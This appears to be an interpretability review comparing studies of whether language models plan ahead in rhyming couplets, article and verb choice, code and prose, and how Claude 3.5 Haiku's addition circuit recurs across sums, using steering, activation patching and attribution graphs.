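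The newline has no sound of its own, so activity there can carry the rhyme only if attention has copied it from earlier in the line. This copying happens before the model writes any of the second line. If changing only the activity at the newline alters the rhyme, while the activity at "night" stays intact, the model must be using the copy, which suggests a stored plan.

Even then, the copy might hold only a rhyme family and not a specific word. The position of the information also doesn't show when the model uses it. A model that stores nothing at the newline could still attend to "night" before each word of the second line and select every word to suit the rhyme.

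### Does looking back count as planning?

Maar and colleagues would call it planning if the information affects the words in between. For forward planning alone, they consider successful steering enough evidence. They argue that changing the activity at the end of the first line could not have changed the rhyme predictably if the model held no representation of the coming rhyme there.

Hanna and Ameisen also count it as forward planning when Qwen3 looks back at the first line. The sound features at the end of that line represent the rhyme the model will write, and they cause the model to write it. Under their definition, it doesn't matter that Qwen3 usually uses these features only when the second line is about half finished.

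The trouble with this argument is that it applies to almost anything a model remembers. If a story introduces a character called Maria and names her again fifty words later, replacing the first "Maria" would predictably change the second, but few people would say that the model had planned the second mention while reading the first. Rhyme is a slightly better case for planning, because the model has to turn "night" into a different word, but it could still do that at the last moment.

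Hanna and Ameisen guard against this by also requiring backward planning before they count a case as full planning. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model hasn't chosen it to prepare for "Austin".

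*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) draws a distinction between "pre-caching" and "breadcrumbs" that helps to separate the two positions. A model pre-caches if it computes something at one token because a later token will need it. It leaves breadcrumbs if what it computes for the current token happens to be useful later. The experiments pointed mainly to breadcrumbs in small models such as GPT-2, and to a larger role for pre-caching in larger models.

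*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs account for Gemma 2. The study trained a linear map on the residual stream to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that serve the immediate next token. The study used ordinary text, where preparing for later tokens is less useful than in a couplet.

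A model's representation of the sound of "night" at the word itself is close to a breadcrumb, since it comes with reading the word. A representation of the same sound at the newline is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the next token, the first word of the new line, rarely depends on the rhyme.

"Planning" is a generous term for an effect that appears only at the last word, because a model that retrieves the rhyme from earlier text only near the end of the line fits what Nainani and colleagues call improvisation. If the rhyme also shapes the middle of the line, "planning" is fair wherever the model stores the information, but a separate test is needed to check for that influence.

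### Steering at the last word and at the newline

Maar and colleagues tried their steering vectors at both positions. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in the middle layers of both the base and the instruction-tuned versions.

In these two models, newline steering was slightly less effective than last-word steering, but the lines it produced scored about as well on the measures of planning. These include the regeneration test, which checks whether the words of a line favour its rhyme after the first line is removed. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information bypasses the newline. The original last word is still in the text, and later tokens can attend to it directly, which would weaken a change made only at the newline.

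They tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to one position or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme properly. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well, although its regeneration score was highest with nothing blocked. Presumably the block applied only to tokens in the second line, because otherwise the newline could not have received the sound from the last word.

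This experiment complements the steering because it adds nothing artificial to the model. Gemma 3 27B can rhyme using what it has already stored at the newline when it can't attend to the last word, and using the last word when it can't attend to the newline. So the newline is a sufficient but not necessary source for the rhyme in this model.

Gemma 2 9B also seems to store the rhyme for later use. The feature for words that rhyme with "night", which Maar and colleagues had used for steering, is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, when the couplet is complete and the rhyme is no longer needed. They found this consistently in a sample of 100 couplets. If the newline only reflected the sound of the word before it, the feature should have been active at both newlines.

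Llama 3.1 8B has a feature that responds to the same family of words. On newlines after an -ight word, it is no more active than on words from another rhyme family. This fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui examined the newline in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes to find where the future rhyme can be decoded from the model's activations, then activation patching to find where that information affects the output.

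Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the probes. Ma and Rui removed the second lines, had each model write its own, and trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the model's rhyming word from the residual stream. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position and tested each one on the remaining 200 couplets.

The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, a probe at the newline did far better than that, and much better than probes at the first tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme.

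The newline's accuracy advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 for the 1B model to 0.38 for the 27B model. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but not in Qwen3 or Llama models up to 8B.

The probe results are consistent with planning that emerges with scale in all three families, but they don't establish it, because a model may not use information that a probe can read. Ma and Rui raise this objection, and their patching experiment shows that it applies to nearly every model they tested.

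Ma and Rui made five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first lines are "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Each prompt also supplies the first three words of the second line, here "and hoped that". They patched activity from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, one layer and position at a time. In one successful case, the model completed the second line as "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", even though its prompt contained "fright" instead.

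The model completed the patched prompt from each of five pairs 20 times, giving 100 lines for each layer and position. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline produced the other prompt's rhyme in up to 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%), and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The interval is wide because five pairs are a small sample of couplets, however many times the model completes each one.

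In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word was highly effective, but patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. Patching the newline also had little or no effect in the smaller models of all three families. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but these models still used the last word to produce the rhyme.

Ma and Rui repeated the comparison on the largest model of each family, using steering vectors like Maar and colleagues' and ten rhyme families. Steering at the newline across layers 30 to 40 produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, but steering had no detectable effect in the other two models. This test used many more first lines than the patching did, so the difference between the models doesn't depend on an unusual choice of the five pairs used for patching.

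### How Gemma 3 27B moves the rhyme

In Gemma 3 27B, the newline takes over from the last word about halfway through the model's 62 layers, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. In the early layers, patching the last word was highly effective and patching the newline was not. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the newline rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33.

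In the "fright" and "fear" prompts, the model copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline at about layer 30. If researchers insert "fear" at the last word in layer 10, the model later copies "fear" to the newline, and the second line rhymes with it. Inserting "fear" at the last word in layer 40 is too late, because the newline already has a copy of "fright". A patch at the newline in layer 10 has little effect because the sound of "fright" still arrives later, but a patch there in layer 33 replaces the copy.

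Ma and Rui also replaced the newline's activity in all layers at once. The last word still represented "fright", so the two positions held conflicting information. Gemma 3 27B followed the newline in 67% of lines. This suggests that the model normally relies on the copy stored there, although the attention-blocking experiment showed that it can work without that copy.

Attention heads that attend from the newline to the last word could do the copying. Three heads, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme in 46% of lines.

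That test replaced everything the five heads had written to the newline in the "fear" run. A stricter version, called path patching, isolates what they carry from the last word:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activity replaced by activity from the "fear" prompt, and record what the five heads write to the newline.
2. Run the unaltered "fright" prompt and insert only those recorded outputs at the newline.

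The second run produced the "fear" rhyme, or the equivalent for the other pairs, in 57% of lines. Replacing the newline's entire state at the best layer produced it in 63%, so the five heads account for about 90% of the effect (57/63). Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did MLP layers at the newline.

The 90% figure is imprecise, because both rates come from the same five pairs and the uncertainty range for the ratio extends above 100%. Five was also the number of heads that gave the highest score, which fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. There is still good evidence that a small group of heads does most of the copying, since the random groups scored zero.

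The five heads in Gemma 3 27B bring the rhyme to the newline, whereas Maar and colleagues' two heads in Gemma 2 9B handle the next step, carrying it into the second line. Those two heads attend from the second line to both the first line's last word and the newline, so Gemma 2 9B must have some earlier step that puts the rhyme at the newline, but nobody has traced it.

The five heads also don't necessarily move a plan for a particular word. The patching test changed the last word of the first line in every pair and counted any rhyme for the new word as a success. The results show that Gemma 3 27B stores the rhyme at the newline before it writes the second line, but not that it has already chosen "appear".

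### The smallest models

Jacopin looked for Haiku's pattern in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. He used cross-layer transcoders, as the original study had, but his were much smaller. Attribution graphs weren't available for his setup, so he instead selected features that strongly promote a particular word in the output.

Jacopin's earlier study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), contains a typical example. The prompt is a four-line poem that ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected a feature for "around" at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when he did this at the prompt's final token, just before the missing word, but stayed at about 5 in 100 million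 at every other position.

In a July 2026 correction, he stopped calling that token the planning site and added that the newline has no effect on the rhyme in his models.

The new study repeated the test on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The effect peaked at the final prompt token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In 247 of these, the largest effect was more than ten times the typical level for that prompt, and it was always at the final token.

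The result is very consistent, but it provides little evidence about planning, because steering right before the rhyme may only affect which word comes next. Random features also had their greatest effect there, and the prompt had already supplied the rest of the line, so there was nothing left to plan.

Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline before the last line and had the models write the whole line. He steered at that newline and compared the resulting lines with unsteered ones.

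| Model and transcoder | Injected word opens the line | Line ends in the injected word's rhyme family, unsteered | Same, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 703 of 720 | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 366 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 470 of 540 | 0 of 540 | 4 of 540 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 2 of 180 |

With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the injected "around" almost always became the first word of the line, but the rhyme usually didn't change. One typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which rhymes with "about".

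The increase from 21 to 38 is weak evidence of a redirected rhyme. Some of the 38 lines end in "around" itself, and strong steering towards a word can make the model repeat it. Without such lines, the counts are 17 unsteered and 23 steered, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also tried stricter counts that drop lines with "around" anywhere before the end, and these fell to 4 or 0. They are not very informative, because the steering had put "around" into 703 of the 720 lines and the stricter counts exclude nearly all of those.

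If these models had handled the injected word as Haiku handled "green", many lines would have ended in it. The test could have detected a redirection rate as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the setup, compared with the 70% rate in Haiku. The Qwen3 result is weaker evidence than the other three, because steering hardly affected even the next word in that model.

The choice of features remains a problem. Jacopin looked for features that were good at making the model write a word immediately, which Haiku's "green" feature was not. The features he found may have been the wrong kind to serve as a plan, and his search would have missed a plan in some other form.

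### Replacing the whole newline in Gemma 2 2B

Activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin made pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. He copied Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the newline after that word, at every layer, from one poem into the other, and then had the model write the last line.

Across seven pairings, the other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Patching also did not reduce the original rhyme, which appeared in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it.

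Even without Jacopin's patch, the model rhymed in only about 28% of lines, so no patch could have changed the rhyme in all of them. But if the newline had determined the rhyme, the patch should have changed it in about 350 lines, and it changed it in 11.

The newline contained some information about the preceding word. Its states differed measurably between the two poems, and the patched line began with the word that ended the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 without patching. But Gemma 2 2B doesn't use this information to choose the rhyme. It seems to resemble Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B in both respects.

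Jacopin didn't patch the last word in the same poems, which would have tested whether the method can change a rhyme in this model. Ma and Rui's results make it likely that it can, because patching the last word changed the rhyme in 37% of lines for Gemma 3 1B and 78% for Gemma 3 4B, while patching the newline changed it in 1% and 0%.

So the experiment shows that Gemma 2 2B doesn't depend on the newline for these poems the way Gemma 3 27B does. Jacopin estimates that the experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4% of lines. It doesn't rule out that the model forms a plan early in the new line by attending to the last word, or that the newline holds a weak backup copy, which the intact last word might override. Blocking attention to the last word, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma 3 27B, would test for such a copy.

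Jacopin tested only Gemma 2 2B in this way, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed in poems in the form he needed. He now presents improvisation only as the simplest explanation for the lack of an effect at the newline, rather than as a finding about his models.

### Why size doesn't explain the difference

Model size alone doesn't explain which models store the coming rhyme at the newline. In Gemma 3, the 12B model shows no effect and the 27B model shows a large one. But Gemma 2 9B shows an effect despite being smaller than Gemma 3 12B, and Llama 3.1 70B shows none despite being far larger than Gemma 3 27B.

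Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, so their conclusion that only Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline applies just to their 14 models. Together, their study and Maar and colleagues' found this reliance in two open-weight models, both from Google's Gemma series. Something about the models' design or training presumably matters as well as size, but neither study identifies it.

Differences in tokenization probably don't explain this. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma and the following newline as one token, whereas Gemma 3 keeps them separate. That might have made the newline more useful in Gemma, but the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text the same way and don't use the newline either.

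Each percentage in the table is the share of lines that took the other prompt's rhyme when researchers replaced the activity at that position in every layer. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with high last-word rates and newline rates near zero provide the clearest negative results for the newline. A low newline rate means less for Qwen3 0.6B, because even replacing the activity at its last word almost never produced the other rhyme.

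Ma and Rui describe Gemma 3 27B as the only model whose newline interval excludes zero, but three Qwen3 models have newline rates of 7% with intervals of 3% to 14%, which also exclude zero. These small rates probably don't come from stored rhymes, because they don't grow with model size and Qwen3 0.6B has a higher rate at the newline than at the last word.

| Model | Parameters | Last-word effect | Newline effect | Source |
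|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1% | 7% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 15% | 2% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 42% | 7% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 53% | 2% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 63% | 7% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 76% | 1% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 59% | 2% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 87% | 0% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 79% | 0% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 75% | 2% | Ma and Rui |
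| Gemma 3 | 1B | 37% | 1% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 78% | 0% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 90% | 0% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 85% | 67% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | not patched | 0.9% (0.3% without patching) | Jacopin |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | steering works | steering works, slightly less well | Maar and colleagues |

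## Does the same planning mechanism appear in tasks other than rhyme?

A couplet's second line can reach the same rhyme in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether a model chose the middle words to suit the ending. The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test. A model often has to make it before writing the noun, and the right choice depends on how the noun begins.

Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on the Qwen3 models whose couplets they had studied, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct noun takes "a" for 353 of the descriptions and "an" for the other 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the informative figure is how often a model writes "an" when it should.

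### From "accountant" back to "an"

One prompt was "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", where the first sentence is an example of the expected answer. Qwen3-14B continued with "an". In its attribution graph, features for accounting were active at the last "is" and activated features that promote "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

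The coming noun therefore influenced the word before it, which is backward planning over one word. The accounting features seem to represent the word itself rather than a plan to write it, since they also respond to the word in ordinary text.

When the answer was "a", all five models chose it more than 80% of the time. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never chose "an". The 4B model sometimes did, the 8B model did more often, and only the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "an".

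To test whether the noun features cause the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen used a program to select features that were active at "is". Each feature also had to promote the intended noun, or the noun had to appear in half of the ten texts that most activate the feature. The researchers then set these features to zero when the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one.

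Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Zeroing randomly chosen features also sometimes did harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

Since "a" is the more common article, a model can write it by default and needs information about the noun mainly when the correct article is "an". The experiment is good evidence that the noun leads a model to write "an", but it doesn't show that a model uses a particular noun every time it writes "a".

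The noun features influence the choice of article mostly through later features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while holding all the other features at their original values, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the noun features now did harm as often as it helped. This is evidence against a simpler explanation of the earlier results, in which an "accountant" feature pushes the output toward "an" directly while other features make both articles likely, with no separate step from noun to article.

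The 4B and 8B models had many active noun features when they correctly chose "an" and far fewer when they didn't. Amplifying those few features often corrected the article, so the later part of the circuit seems to work in these models. Their main weakness is that they don't always activate the noun features strongly enough.

### Is "an accountant" just one long word?

A model might treat "an accountant" as a fixed phrase, like a single word made of several tokens, so that writing "an" only starts the phrase. Hanna and Ameisen think this is much less plausible in their second task, where the model completes sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The answer is "is 1", and the model has to work out the number before it can choose the verb.

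All the models chose "are" when it was correct. When the answer was "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4B model was right slightly less than half the time, and the models from 8B up were always right. Changing the number features affected "is" in the same way that changing the noun features affected "an", and again the features' direct effect explained only a small part of the change.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". So they can do the arithmetic. Either they work out the number only after the verb, or they work it out earlier but don't use it to choose the verb.

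The 14B and 32B models behaved differently. When the prompt wrongly supplied "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was. An earlier word can therefore change the number that follows, which makes it harder to tell which determined the other.

### Spanish genders and Chinese measure words

The third task was in Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun. The prompt "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") should lead to "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). This task was harder for the models, and changing the features for the noun had little effect.

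| Choice | Number of examples | Less common answer | How often models gave that answer when it was correct | Effect of changing features for the coming word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | an | never up to 1.7B, over 80% at 14B | large |
| is / are | 360 | is | poor up to 4B, always from 8B | large |
| el / la | 411 | la | rose with size, but never above 60% | little |

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the Spanish result mainly to a lack of features for the upcoming noun, perhaps because Qwen3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese. Some of the features they did find respond to the English word for the noun. English nouns have no gender, so these features would be of little use for choosing the article.

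A test in Chinese suits Qwen3 better. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words. They suppressed the features for the coming noun in one sentence, amplified those from another, and repeated this for all combinations. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and larger models did so in up to 52%.

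The direct push alone had about half that effect, a larger share than in the English tasks. The researchers suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a noun feature alone promotes them. The Chinese result is therefore weaker evidence of a separate step from noun to measure word. It is also based on only ten sentences.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in the same 23 models they used for couplets. They took ten pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered in both directions, giving 20 ordered pairs. For each noun, they used 13 questions to build the steering vector and five to test it. Another seven questions per pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", could be answered with either noun.

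The researchers steered the models at or near the end of the question, before the answer began. This made the target noun more common, though it stayed well below its normal frequency on questions that strongly suggested the other noun. Steering worked better on the neutral questions. The articles also shifted in all 23 models. When the researchers steered from "elephant" toward "whale", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often.

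Maar and colleagues conclude that planning isn't specific to poetry. However, the two nouns in each pair always need different articles, so a steering vector that separates "elephant" questions from "whale" questions may also separate "an" from "a". It could then change the article without first changing the planned noun, and the new article would make the new noun more likely. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would have been a useful control. If the noun changed while the article stayed the same, the vector would at least have to contain information about the noun.

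A smaller test on Gemma 3 27B addresses this better. It used questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". On questions with the answer 3, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On the keys question, the rates were 93% and 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb.

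The rest of the test is less encouraging. If the question about the keys was one of the ten test questions with that answer, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4% average. Steering in the other direction, from 1 to 3, changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced the matching answer, "3". Maar and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Maar and colleagues also checked whether Gemma 2 9B answers questions using the two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line of a couplet. Those heads contributed little, while a different head, in layer 39, and the final MLP layers seemed particularly important. They describe the circuits for the two tasks as similar overall but different in detail, though they give no figures for this comparison.

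### Planning in code

Planning further ahead is useful when writing code, because the first line of a function often commits the model to one way of solving the problem. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. As with the carrot couplet, they required that suppressing a feature for a later token both remove that token and change the code leading up to it.

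They left a case undecided if suppression produced nonsense or if the later token already appeared in the prompt, since the model might just be attending to it there. They classified 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Because the other 36 are unclassified, these counts are weak evidence of how often Gemma plans when it writes code.

One exercise was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Gemma normally starts with "digits.sort()". Just before it wrote "digits", a feature that promotes "sort" was active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model started with "max_num = 0" and wrote a loop that finds the largest single digit, which fails the tests. The model writes "digits" because "sort" comes next, much as it chooses "an" because of the word that follows.

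In another exercise, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. It wrote "sorted(marks", then a comma and an instruction to use the item with index 1. Suppressing a feature for "1" made Gemma close the bracket instead of writing the comma. The comma would have come eight tokens before the "1", a longer distance than in the previous exercise.

The longest-range example of planning is doubtful. The exercise begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the correct formula contains the factor (n + 2). Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for this "2" back to a feature at the word "find". But "find" comes before "tetrahedral", and the model's activity at one token can't depend on later tokens, so that feature can't represent a plan for this formula. Features closer to the formula might still represent one.

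The study also reports no comparison with random features. Some of its interventions were strong enough to turn the output into gibberish, so when the model changed its approach after suppression, it might sometimes have done so only because the intervention disrupted it. Hanna and Ameisen did compare against random features, which makes their result for "an" more secure.

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

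That may be so, but the planning exercises might also be harder. In Qwen3, the base models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at "a" and "an" and much worse at "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, because instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics, while the sentences about professions look more like ordinary text.

### Rivers and foxes in ordinary prose

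In all these tasks, researchers knew in advance which later word to look for. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran a more open-ended search in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had one language model label Gemma-2-2B's attribution graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and another select ten graphs that looked interesting. They read those ten and presented two.

One snippet was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the snippet mentions no water. Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning.

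This could be the same pattern as with "an accountant", with the upcoming river leading the model to write "Fork". But "North Fork" is a typical name for a branch of a river, so river features would help predict "Fork" even if the model had not planned any particular later word. The researchers report no steering on this example, and they selected it from a thousand, so it is worth following up but is not evidence that planning is common in prose.

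Hanna and Ameisen tested a similar idea with interventions and found little evidence for it. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second one that introduces a new animal. In some models, including Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. Dong and colleagues (2025) had treated such success as evidence of planning. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, the new animal appeared in less than 10% of cases.

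The models may have stored the choice at several tokens, so this doesn't rule out a plan. But the wording gives little sign of one. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives could describe many other animals.

### One pattern, separate circuits

The successful cases of planning share a pattern, in which features for a coming word activate features for whatever has to precede it. But Hanna and Ameisen think a model learns this separately for each task, once the model is large enough and the task is common enough in training for planning to be useful. For example, English text constantly requires a choice between "a" and "an", while rhyming couplets are rare.

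This would explain why the abilities don't develop together. Qwen3-8B always chose "is" correctly but often missed "an". The 14B model handled both but did poorly with "la" and showed little backward planning in couplets. But some of this unevenness could have other causes. A model that hasn't learned a Spanish noun's gender may choose the wrong article even if its planning mechanism is general.

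Under any theory, the circuits would contain different features at the point where they produce their output, because one has to end in "an" and another in "is". Stronger evidence for separate circuits would be parts that could serve several tasks but don't. The attention heads in Gemma 2 9B are the best example so far, because rhymes and answers both require moving information about a coming word to the position where it is used. Nobody has reported disabling the parts that support "an" in Qwen3 and testing whether the model then writes worse couplets.

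Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning develops late. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a text that someone else has written. If it fails to predict "an", the text still contains "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict next. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. They didn't test this hypothesis.

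## Is the pathway for one addition used for other sums, formats and models?

Addition is the easiest of the three behaviours to test for recurrence within Claude 3.5 Haiku, because researchers can list all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each with one correct answer. They have to write or collect couplets and two-fact questions. Comparing Haiku with open-weight models is harder, because the studies of those models used different methods and describe addition in different terms.

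### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" looks quite different from the method children learn at school. Children start with the last digits. Six plus nine makes 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then they add three, five and the carried 1 to get 9.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Lindsey and colleagues, who reproduce the graph, describe a chain from "add something near 57" to "add something near 36 to something near 60", then to "the sum is near 92". Another finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results favour 95. In the fuller graph, the size path splits into a rough path and a more precise one, so the usual description of two paths is a simplification.

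Neither path could give the answer alone. A number near 92 might be 90 or 94, and a number ending in 5 might be 15 or 85. But if the estimate of 92 is right to within about five, 95 is the only number in that range ending in 5. This method needs no carrying, because the estimate already puts the sum in the nineties.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the researchers call it a lookup-table feature. Ameisen and colleagues explain why such a step is necessary. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers a and b directly. Its input, before the threshold, is a contribution from each number added together:

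f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both terms on the left must be positive (taking the threshold as zero). At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is wrongly active for 1+3 or 2+4. Features therefore can't detect a sum in one step. Earlier features have to detect particular combinations, such as 1+4, which later features can group by sum.

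Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number did the opposite. The two paths are therefore at least partly separate in Haiku itself, not just in the graph.

With the final 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one that 9+9 would give. With the final 9 suppressed, it answered 91. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 98 but not the 91, because 6+6 would have made the answer 92.

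When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. Their graph for the answer "95" in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including the same lookup-table and sum features, so the model's explanation was wrong. The comparison also shows that the model used the same mechanism for an ordinary question as for a bare sum. This meets the strictest standard for recurrence because the same features took part.

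### One feature across 10,000 sums

A graph of 36+59 can show that a feature was active on that sum, but not which other sums activate it. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. They displayed each feature's results as an operand plot, a square grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell shows how active the feature was on one sum.

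The pattern in the grid shows what the feature responds to. A feature for "the first number ends in 6" produces ten parallel stripes. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a diagonal band, because sums with the same total lie along a diagonal. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 produces regularly spaced dots. A perfect version of it would be active on 200 of the 10,000 sums, 100 in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and 100 in which the endings are swapped.

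A single plot therefore tests recurrence over many sums at once. If the feature were active only for 36+59, the plot would contain one dot. The regular pattern means that Haiku uses the same feature for 16+89, a sum of a different size. For 47+28 it needs a different lookup-table feature, one for 7 and 8, so the arrangement can recur there without this particular feature.

An operand plot shows only a feature's activity, and the suppression tests described above used only 36+59. To study the other sums, Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections between features, which they call virtual weights. A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature affects another through the residual stream, and it is the same on every prompt. Many virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums.

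Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the individual numbers connected to lookup-table features, and these connected to features for the sum. This is good evidence that Haiku has the same kind of circuit for other two-digit sums, although a suppression test on each sum would be stronger evidence.

### Reuse in tables and citations

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues noticed this while looking through texts that activate the feature, and they present three examples.

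The first is a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurement periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45. The second is a table of business costs, where the figure rises by about $9,000 a month. The last entry is $26,880, so the next should begin with 35.

The third is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Citations like this are relatively common among the texts that activate the feature.

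Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many contexts they examined. They write that there is "often" a reason to expect a number ending in 5 when the feature is active, but give no rate. The three examples therefore show that Haiku can reuse the feature outside written sums, but not how consistently it does so.

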